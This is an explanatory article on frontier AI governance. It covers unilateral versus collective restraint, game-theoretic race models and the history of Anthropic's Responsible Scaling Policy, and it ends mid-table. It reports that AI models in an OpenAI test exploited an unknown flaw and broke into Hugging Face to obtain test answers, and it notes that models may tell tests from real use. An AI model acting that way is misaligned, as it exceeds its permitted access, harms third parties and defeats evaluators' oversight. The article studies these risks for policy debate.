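# High standards for individual AI companies and collective governance of frontier AI development

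## Two ways to make frontier AI developers careful

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability reached so far. These companies mostly decide for themselves how thoroughly to test and protect their models. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries, found that most risk management in the field was still voluntary. People who want developers to be more careful have proposed two approaches: holding each company to a high standard whatever its rivals do, and binding all of them at once through an agreement or a law.

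Competition makes it hard for an AI company to decide whether to slow down alone. Doing so may let a less careful company take the lead, but if it waits for everyone else, it may never slow down.

### The developers and the distance between them

Three American companies led frontier AI development in late 2026: Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models; and Google, whose laboratory Google DeepMind builds Gemini. Meta and xAI (Elon Musk's company, which recent rankings list as SpaceXAI) also compete at or near the frontier. The leading Chinese developers include Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

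Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares models, combines nine evaluations into one index. On 27 October Anthropic's best model scored 58, OpenAI's 57, Google's 50 and Moonshot's 46. The best models whose weights anyone could download scored 32. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has a copy can run it.) Anthropic, Google and OpenAI then all released new flagships within ten days, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks OpenAI's new model second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon third with 60, ten points more than Google's best model had scored about three weeks earlier.

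Ranking the companies by users' preferences gives a different order. Arena is a site where people vote on models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. In the last week of November, Google led there with 1527 points, ahead of Meta with 1512 and Anthropic with 1507, according to IT之家's Chinese round-up *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). The highest-ranked Chinese model was Moonshot's, in 22nd place with 1488. On Arena's separate list for web design and coding, xAI's Grok 4.7 came 29th.

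The research group Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, counting from public release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from that estimate and adds two months, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their strongest models in-house for months. It also cites an estimate that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. The American laboratories are much closer to each other than to their Chinese competitors. When one release can close a gap of several points, a delay of a few months looks like a major disadvantage to a developer considering one.

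### The harms at issue

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects such as those on jobs. The dispute over frontier developers is mostly about the most serious cases of malicious use and malfunction. In malicious use, someone gets a model's help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies' own security analyses indicate that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in cyber operations.

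Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or stop a system. The incident that most shaped the debate came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well two models, one of them unreleased, could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's account, as retold in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the models used a previously unknown flaw to reach a machine with internet access, inferred that Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, might hold the solutions to the test, and broke in. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), grants that the damage was minimal. He worries, without giving a probability, that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, no better behaved, could seize computers across the whole internet.

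The speed of development adds to the concern. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems develop more capable successors, and in its full form they do so without human involvement. Anthropic said in 2026 that the field was "not there yet" (quoted in Scientific American), but partial forms had arrived. Fortune (2026) reported in September, from OpenAI's own figures, that the company's agents produced more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. Both figures are the companies' own measurements of volume, and more output need not mean equally faster progress. Still, if AI systems came to build their successors entirely, any fault in how people monitor and secure them would matter far more.

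Some people therefore propose pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. As Amodei describes it, companies continue training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators confirm that they have. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relays Daniel Eth's comparison of a pause to putting a foot on the brakes, and of pacing to not strapping a rocket engine to the car unless someone can turn it off.

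### What a developer can decide alone

A developer can take many precautions without anyone else's consent. For example, it can decide whether and when to train a model. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Pretraining is the long and costly first stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data.

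A company also decides how its own staff use a model before any customer sees it. The Hugging Face break-in began in an internal test, so a company that is careful only at release can be careful too late. One possible rule for this stage is a fixed waiting period before a company may use a new model to help develop more capable ones.

Developers can release a model without giving everyone full access to it. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, to approved security customers. According to TecAdmin, Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms, and only organisations it has vetted get the form with fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. But a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot withdraw them.

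Security also matters, because a thief who copies a model's weights can escape every restriction the developer placed on its customers. According to UA.News, Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters and says it has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Finally, a developer chooses what to disclose, including whether to publish a risk report, which assesses the dangers of its models and the safeguards in place.

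Many developers set out such decisions in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most of the commitments are tied to capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. For example, a company might promise that if a model can substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, it will not release the model until certain protections work. Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and has since made some of its promises depend on what rivals do. Thresholds also depend on reliable tests, and Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous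 ability.

### The case for each approach

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) makes the fullest argument for one company holding itself to a high standard. Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train their models, examine them and hold them back. A careful company therefore immediately lowers the risk from its own models, and it can also lower the risk from other developers' models. Rivals can adopt the safety methods it publishes, and the public can use its risk reports to judge the industry. Good practice also attracts staff. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He calls this a race to the top.

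The argument is attractive because a company can act on it immediately. Its weakest part is the claim that one company's conduct will influence the rest, which Amodei supports here largely with his own experience of hiring. He also concedes that the leading company influences others most, but speeds up the whole field by staying in the lead.

Those who favour collective rules start from that competition. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier companies, describes intense pressure on each company and each country not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together. A developer that stops by itself bears the loss while its rivals share the benefit. It also can't tell whether others are being as careful. OpenAI was in this position when it suspended training and testing of its most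 capable models in September 2026, and its *People must remain in control of the future* gives the difficulty as a reason for shared standards. Perhaps the best argument on this side is that a good example moves companies that care about their reputation or their recruits, whereas a binding rule with a working check behind it also reaches the developer that cares about neither.

However, "collective" governance can mean two different things. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* observes that OpenAI wants laboratories to agree on thresholds among themselves, while Anthropic wants a statute. OpenAI's plan does not yet include a designated verifier or any consequence for a breach. Without these, a company can sincerely support a common limit while continuing much as before.

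The intermediate position makes some measures unilateral commitments, which a company keeps whatever its rivals do, and others conditional commitments, which apply only if rivals do the same or lapse if they don't. Amodei's September plan includes both kinds. Anthropic committed immediately to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Common limits on the rate of progress would start only once other companies in democratic countries joined and governments supported them, and worldwide limits would also need an understanding with authoritarian states.

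People still disagree about which measures a company should take regardless of what its rivals do. Security, disclosure and outside checks seem to qualify, since they are useful even if no other company adopts them. A long halt is harder to judge because its value depends so heavily on what rivals do in the meantime. Anthropic's six-week delay suggests that companies need not wait for an agreement, at least for short delays.

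### Who holds what

The heads of the leading companies say they favour pacing together. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed the essay. It adds that new products were still coming out in early October. Pacing in Amodei's sense permits that. But the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think Anthropic's earlier proposal for a global slowing mechanism was a genuine call to slow down.

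Others hold that a company must stop if it cannot show that its next system is safe, whatever its rivals do, because a competitor's recklessness does not make the company's own product safer. Amodei accepts a version of this, since he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's current standard "woefully inadequate" and sees no explanation of how Amodei would find out that he was wrong.

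A third group trusts only law, because a company can rewrite a voluntary promise that becomes expensive to keep. Mowshowitz leans toward this view, though he praises some voluntary steps. He rejects the idea that companies will simply behave responsibly, and he also doubts the value of legal reporting requirements unless someone independent judges the reports. Amodei partly agrees with this group, saying that only legislation can secure wide compliance.

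Opponents of any slowdown argue that it would give China the lead and delay AI's benefits, and some critics call an understanding among rivals a cartel. Amodei shares the first two concerns enough to call a full stop "infeasible and undesirable". Some signatories of the employees' statement also have doubts. The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

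### Events from 2023 to November 2026

- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, publishes an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments.
- **September 2023:** Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy.
- **November 2023:** Governments hold the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Summits follow in Seoul (May 2024) and Paris (February 2025).
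- **February 2026:** The second *International AI Safety Report* appears.
- **June 2026:** Anthropic raises the idea of a global mechanism to slow or pause development. Days later OpenAI proposes an international organisation with a similar power, The Decoder reports.
- **July 2026:** OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face during a test. Employees of frontier companies publish *Pacing the Frontier*. Hassabis proposes an industry-wide body to test frontier models.
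- **August 2026:** The White House plans to vet frontier models before wide release. No formal agreement to slow down exists, notes Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*
- **September 2026:** Amodei publishes his three-step plan. OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models, and in OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* the company calls for common measurements and incident reporting. Six companies sign a voluntary White House accord; its signatories later agree to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).
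- **19 November 2026:** Anthropic lists its shares on the Nasdaq exchange.
- **22 November 2026:** OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls for shared measures of AI progress, by the dating in Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).
- **30 November 2026:** Amodei sets out five principles for a federal law and announces Anthropic's delay. Hours later OpenAI proposes industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities.

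## What one developer's restraint does to total risk

A developer that slows down makes its own systems safer but may let a less careful rival take the lead. Several researchers have built small mathematical models to work out which effect is larger. The numbers are illustrative, but the models show which facts the answer depends on.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so every precaution slows it down. The team with the highest score finishes first, and only its safety level matters. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

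A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

In the simplest case the teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. Suppose one of n teams cuts its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. However, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the cut only adds danger, so it loses ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which gives

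s = μ / (e × n)

or complete safety if that figure is above 1. More teams and more enmity therefore mean less safety. A high μ means that skill decides the race and skimping gains little, so teams take more care.

The results change when teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the most risk, because they need it most. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is far ahead can afford to be careful, and one with a rival close behind cannot. Putting μ = 2 into the formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

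| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. They also found that although adding teams usually raises the risk, it lowers the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more to winning than cutting safety does (high μ). The winner is then rarely one of the weak teams that cut safety.

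The model makes the strong assumptions that nothing matters after the first team finishes, that each team chooses its safety level once, and that no customer, court or regulator punishes carelessness. It also has all teams follow the same rule, so it doesn't directly show what happens if only one restrains itself, but we can calculate this from the same set-up. Take two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1, neither of which knows its own or its rival's capability. Both choose s = 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. If one switches to complete safety and the other doesn't change, the careful team wins only one race in eight. Total risk still falls, to about 44%, because the rival is no more dangerous than the careful team was before the switch. If the rival knows about the switch and adjusts, its best choice is to raise its own safety to about 0.82, since it can now win while taking less risk. Total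 risk then drops to about 12%.

That last figure holds only if the rival sees the commitment and believes it. Still, the calculation shows that one developer's restraint can reduce total risk even when everyone is racing. It can backfire when the developer that slows down was already the safer one, or when its rivals respond by taking more risk.

### The conditions for cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked when companies would be careful together. Suppose a company gets a if both it and its rival are careful, b if only it is careful, c if only the rival is, and d if neither is. It thinks the rival will be careful with probability p. Being careful is then the rational choice if

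p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

Askell and colleagues use this inequality to identify five conditions that favor cooperation. It helps if companies trust each other more (a higher p), if they gain more from being careful together (a), and if a company loses less when it is careful alone (b). It also helps if a company gains less by exploiting a careful rival (c), and if everyone suffers more when nobody is careful (d).

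Trust alone may not make care rational. With the invented payoffs a = 3, b = 0, c = 4 and d = 1, the companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which carelessness has the higher payoff whatever the rival does. If a liability law cuts c from 4 to 2, care becomes rational once p exceeds one half. If careful companies also lose less when they act alone, so that b rises to 0.5, the threshold falls to one third. Similarly, Askell and colleagues think drug companies, which also want to reach the market quickly, avoid a race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customers make carelessness expensive.

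They acknowledge their simplifications. They assume that moving first brings at least a moderate advantage, although in many markets latecomers do better. Real companies are careful to different degrees, and outsiders may be unable to tell how careful. AI development may also have no end point, in which case companies interact repeatedly and can reward or punish each other, so a single-round analysis is probably too pessimistic.

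Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model the continuing version, in which two firms choose their speed of development at every moment, up to a maximum of 1, while safety research advances at a slower fixed speed g. Once the leading firm's capability passes what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β.

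Whether firms race or pace themselves depends on how dangerous racing is. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent joint pacing isn't. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing isn't. Between the two cutoffs, both are possible, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the hazard is 0.9, between cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. Both firms would do better if they both paced, but a leader that slows down for a while against a rival that never does earns about 1.5% less than it would by racing. Above the upper cutoff, the leader gains by slowing for a while even if the rival keeps racing. So whether restraint is a sacrifice depends partly on the size of the danger and on whether the company's managers recognise it.

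Fudenberg and Koh also differ from Armstrong and colleagues on information. The longer a company keeps a new AI model in-house, the larger the lead it can build before its rival notices, and the harder it is to sustain pacing. In Armstrong and colleagues' analysis, knowledge is dangerous because teams choose once and can't respond to each other. Frontier developers' situation is much more like the one Fudenberg and Koh study, because they release new models every few weeks or months and watch each other closely.

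In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants tended to copy their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. If companies behave in the same way, a leader that slows down could make its rival more careful, both by setting an example and by narrowing the gap. But if the leader fell behind, it would be more tempted to choose the unsafe option. The participants were not companies, however, and the race was artificial.

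Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a related point about governments in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. They argue that a government that races to build it makes its opponent more likely to race, so racing may not even be in its own interest. Supporters of racing, they say, treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is best whatever the opponent does.

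### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much of a lead a careful developer can lose before total risk rises. The careful developer finishes first with probability 0.6, and its system carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. Its only rival finishes first with probability 0.4, and its system carries a 20% risk. As in the race model, only the first finisher matters. Total risk is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20% = 14%.

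The careful developer now slows down. Its own risk falls to 5%, and its chance of finishing first falls to q. Total risk becomes

0.05q + 0.20(1 − q) = 0.20 − 0.15q

which is lower than 14% only if q is above 0.4. The developer can therefore lose up to a third of its chance of winning before its restraint does harm.

Now suppose that the careful developer's example also leads its rival to reduce its risk to 15%. Total risk is then 0.15 − 0.10q, and the break-even point is q = 0.1, so the careful developer's restraint lowers total risk as long as its chance of finishing first is above 10%. If both developers reach 5%, total risk is 5% whichever finishes first.

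| Careful developer's chance of finishing first | Total risk if the rival stays at 20% | Total risk if the rival improves to 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 11% | 9% |
| 40% | 14% | 11% |
| 20% | 17% | 13% |
| 10% | 18.5% | 14% |
| 0% | 20% | 15% |

Much therefore depends on how the rival reacts. If it instead sees a chance to win, hurries, and raises its risk to 25%, the break-even point is q = 0.55, and the careful developer can give up almost nothing.

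People disagree about which reaction is more likely. The forum post *what if anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* imagines Anthropic stopping capabilities work for three months, putting everything into safety and letting outsiders check. It predicts that this would put enormous pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind to follow, but calls the scenario highly speculative. Many developers have adopted safety frameworks since 2023, but that alone doesn't show that they did so because of another developer's example.

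The kind of restraint a company chooses also matters. In this example, better security that cut the careful developer's risk from 10% to 8% without delaying it would lower the total to 12.8%, with no need to guess how the rival will react. A long delay is a gamble on q, and it lowers the developer's own risk only if the developer learns something useful in the meantime. The essay *on restraining ai development for the sake of safety* supports restraint but opposes giving up technical safety work for it. The example backs this position, because without that work the developer's risk might never fall from 10% to 5%.

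### If every developer's systems add risk

Developers that don't finish first may matter too. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon is dangerous whether its developer is in first or third place. So is a model that breaks into other companies' computers during a test, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026.

Suppose the two developers in the example both finish and their risks are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%. If the careful developer cuts its risk to 5%, the total falls to 24%, however far behind that developer ends up. If its example also brings the rival's risk down to 15%, the total is about 19%. The restraint raises the total only if it pushes the rival's risk above about 24%.

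Which version is more accurate depends on the danger. The race model fits if one very capable system could escape control and determine everyone's future, or if the first company to succeed could prevent later accidents. Misuse, theft and smaller failures of control add up across developers, so the case against slowing down alone is much weaker for these risks.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing laboratories, where a catastrophe at any one destroys the prospects of all. Each laboratory decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Laboratories that race spend half of their computing power on capabilities and reach the final stage in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe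 on the way.

If one laboratory cuts its capabilities research to almost nothing, its two rivals cut theirs too, but only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. It would fall to 6% if the same limit bound all three laboratories, so one laboratory's restraint achieves 27% of the reduction in risk that a shared limit would. A milder cut, to 10% of computing power, lowers the risk to 68% if one laboratory makes it and to 52% if all three do.

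The rivals continue because each counts the commercial value of getting ahead but only part of the danger it adds. Gan calculates how much a month's delay must reduce the danger to be worthwhile. Three laboratories acting together would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25 points in cumulative hazard (roughly, percentage points of risk when the risk is small). A racing laboratory would need a reduction of 8.3 points. Of this, 0.25 reflects impatience, another 0.5 arises because the laboratory bears only a third of the danger it adds, and the remaining 7.5 is the commercial value of getting ahead.

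Gan rightly concludes that one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, but a fall of 18 percentage points would still be an enormous reduction in risk from one company's decision. Neither figure is a forecast. Gan takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumes the size of the prize for winning, and holds safety spending fixed. Gan then sets how strongly the odds of winning depend on arriving early so that racing laboratories use half of their computing power for capabilities. The rivals' response isn't certain even within the model. If one laboratory makes a small cut, they slow down if the prize is large compared with the rest of what they stand to lose, and speed up if it is small.

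### Pauses that bind only some developers

The debate about partial pauses took shape in the autumn of 2023, when Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was new. Some people who promoted such policies said openly that they would prefer a worldwide, enforced pause that also covered the production of AI chips. They didn't expect to get one, and they were unsure whether a pause by a few developers or countries would be any better than none.

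They worried that chips and algorithms would keep improving during a pause, so developers could move much faster when it ended. Researchers might also move to countries with laxer rules. And if compliance depended on trust, the people most concerned about AI would stop building it while the least concerned carried on.

They didn't reject every partial pause. They thought an American law against training models larger than the biggest existing ones would probably be good, even without agreement abroad, because it would show other countries how seriously the United States took the danger. A pause by executive order seemed bad to them because it would be weakly enforced and the next president could easily cancel it.

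The conditional pause was a compromise in which developers would stop only if a model crossed a capability threshold before the protections were ready. More people could agree to this than to an immediate halt, and safety researchers would have stronger models to study when the pause came. One supporter thought that very good policies of this kind, backed by international regulation, could cut the risk tenfold. A critic thought a fifth was more realistic, since a few extra years might not be enough if making AI safe was very hard. Others objected that the approach let companies continue until somebody proved that a model was dangerous, and that it could use up political attention that might otherwise produce a stricter law.

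*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) presents a later model in which a pause can lower total risk even if the laboratory learns nothing about safety while it waits. The pause adds months of exposure to the AI models that already exist. But because computing power keeps growing, the laboratory then catches up faster and spends less time exposed at each of the later, more capable stages. In the paper's calibration, a pause that begins before month 12.8 lowers total risk, and a later one raises it. This result is easily reversed, because faster catch-up can add risk if danger grows more than proportionally with speed. The model also covers only one laboratory, so it doesn't show what happens when a rival uses the pause to take the lead.

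### "If we do not build it, someone worse will"

Many employees of frontier developers justify their work by saying others would build the same systems less carefully. Anthropic used a version of this argument in 2026, when it made some of its promises depend on its rivals. Remmelt (2026), in *If ‘bad guys’ don't pause, do you?*, breaks the reasoning into eight premises. They include the claims that some developers will keep going for profit or power even if everyone may die, that a pause by careful developers wouldn't stop them, and that a careful developer that falls behind can no longer make the most advanced AI safer.

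In the worked example, the argument for staying in the race is that total risk rises from 14% to 20% if the careful developer leaves, because the rival is then certain to finish first.

This assumes that the rival would behave the same way without a competitor. If it would instead take its time and reduce its risk to 12%, the careful developer's departure would make the world safer. The race models give some support to that possibility, since in most of their cases fewer competitors mean less danger. In Gan's calibration, the risk of catastrophe is 53% with two racing laboratories and 75% with three. However, the laboratories in these models are all alike, while the argument is about a company that is more careful than those that would remain.

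How replaceable a company is also depends on which of its contributions is being replaced. The leading American developers are so closely matched that any one of them could probably leave the market for a year without customers missing much. Its safety research and public testimony might be harder to replace. The essay *a frontier ai company should shut down* imagines a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars closing because it fears that its product could kill everyone, and argues that governments would have to take notice. This is a guess about politics, but the replaceability argument leaves out the warning such a closure would give, which would remain even if a rival supplied the missing product.

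A more basic problem is that the argument can justify almost anything, because it judges a company against its worst competitor and not by whether its own conduct is acceptable. In the example, a developer with a 19% risk of causing a catastrophe could still claim to be improving on one with 20%. Two companies can each believe that the other is worse, and both continue. An arms dealer can defend selling to a warlord in the same way. Governments can use this reasoning too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Experience rarely proves the argument wrong, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the company had stopped.

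Defenders reply that an argument can be open to abuse and still be correct in a particular case. If a careful company's departure would make a catastrophe more likely, they argue, keeping its conscience clean would not help the victims. They add that a company at the frontier can study the most capable models, publish what it learns and show lawmakers which precautions are practical. Some also set a limit, as Amodei does by promising to stop if safe AI came to look impossible.

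The argument about access to frontier models seems the most persuasive of these, but it supports less than its defenders often want. It is a reason to stay close to the frontier and do safety work, but it doesn't by itself justify pushing the frontier forward. In the example, the careful developer's participation also stops helping well before Amodei's limit, the point where safety becomes impossible. A company that relies on the argument could make it testable by publishing its estimates of its own and its rivals' risk, and saying in advance how small the difference would have to be for it to stop.

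## How Anthropic's promises changed from fixed to conditional

From 2023 until early 2026, Anthropic promised to stop developing more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. It now promises to delay only in certain situations, which depend on its competitors. Anthropic was the first developer to publish a policy of this kind, and its reasons for the change would apply to any developer in a close race.

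### The original promise

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect on 19 September 2023. In it, Anthropic set out levels of dangerous ability and the protections it would need at each. It called these sets of protections AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 added stricter safeguards against misuse and theft, for models that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. If Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. (GovAI is a research organisation that studies AI governance.)

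Anthropic promised to meet standards for ASL-4 and above that it had left largely undefined. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away, and that it had hoped to fill in the details as it learned more.

Supporters called these promises if-then commitments. The promises depended on what the model could do and, in ordinary circumstances, not on what rivals did. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

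However, Anthropic could always rewrite its Responsible Scaling Policy, and every version warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones, according to Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Karnofsky is not neutral, since he helped devise such policies in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, joined Anthropic in January 2025, and is married to its president.

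Under version 1.0, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024, it could also lower its safeguards if a rival was passing a capability threshold without equivalent protections and this put the world at serious risk. In that case, Anthropic would publicly acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

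Anthropic also gave itself more room to decide when the promise applied. With version 2.0, in October 2024, it replaced fixed tests that its board had approved in advance with a general argument that a model was far enough from a threshold. It also extended the time between full assessments from three months to six. A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own no longer triggered stronger protections automatically. With version 2.1, in March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before it built models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, Anthropic released version 2.2, which no longer required ASL-3 security to stop theft by sophisticated insiders.

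Anthropic gave a reason for each change. It said, for example, that fixed tests went out of date and that few employees could steal a model anyway. Several of these reasons are plausible, but the pause promise was never as firm as it sounded, because it depended so much on definitions that the company could revise.

### What Anthropic now promises to do alone

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to carry out its own plans whatever its rivals do, but says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations alone. The policy lists both for four kinds of dangerous ability.

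| If AI systems can... | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model |
| Help expert-backed teams make new weapons far deadlier than COVID-19 | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses, identify the most worrying routes to such weapons, and advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security that could stop most operations by leading state hackers |
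| Secretly sabotage work that people rely on, in a way that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Describe the models' abilities, their tendencies and the monitoring in risk reports | Make a strong argument that the models will not do this |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical AI development, examine the models' behaviour, and test safeguards more thoroughly | Make a strong argument that neither users, states, company insiders (including the chief executive) nor the models themselves will cause a catastrophe |

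Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet the standard it proposes for the industry on sabotage and known weapons. It makes no such forecast for new weapons or automated research. The gap between what it plans and what it thinks necessary is therefore greatest for the most dangerous abilities.

In its recommendations, Anthropic also no longer lists specific controls. It instead asks developers for a strong argument, and concedes that they may have very different ideas of a good one. It thinks outside bodies should eventually judge these arguments for all frontier developers. Until then, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, usually decide whether Anthropic's own arguments are good enough.

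The Frontier Safety Roadmap, one of two new documents Anthropic added to the policy, sets public goals for security, alignment (making models behave as intended), safeguards and policy. The company promises to report on its progress, but says that the goals are not "hard commitments". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives an example. In February 2026 the company set itself a deadline of 1 January 2027 to find jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards, at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders to whom it offers rewards for finding them. It built an automated system, compared the results itself with those of its reward programmes from April to September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October.

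The company also promises a risk report every three to six months. In each one it must estimate the danger that remains after its protections, state whether it thinks it has crossed a threshold, and explain why the benefits of going ahead justify the risk.

Anthropic may sometimes want to continue partly because other companies' systems would be dangerous anyway. If it judges the risk from the whole industry to be high, it must then compare its models and protections with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic must therefore publicly defend the argument that someone worse would build the technology anyway. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must also approve the report.

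Anthropic must get an outside review of a report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated research, and Anthropic has removed information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive an almost complete copy of the report and publish their own assessment.

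### What competitors have to do first

Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, which it lists in Appendix A of the policy.

| Situation | Promise |
|---|---|
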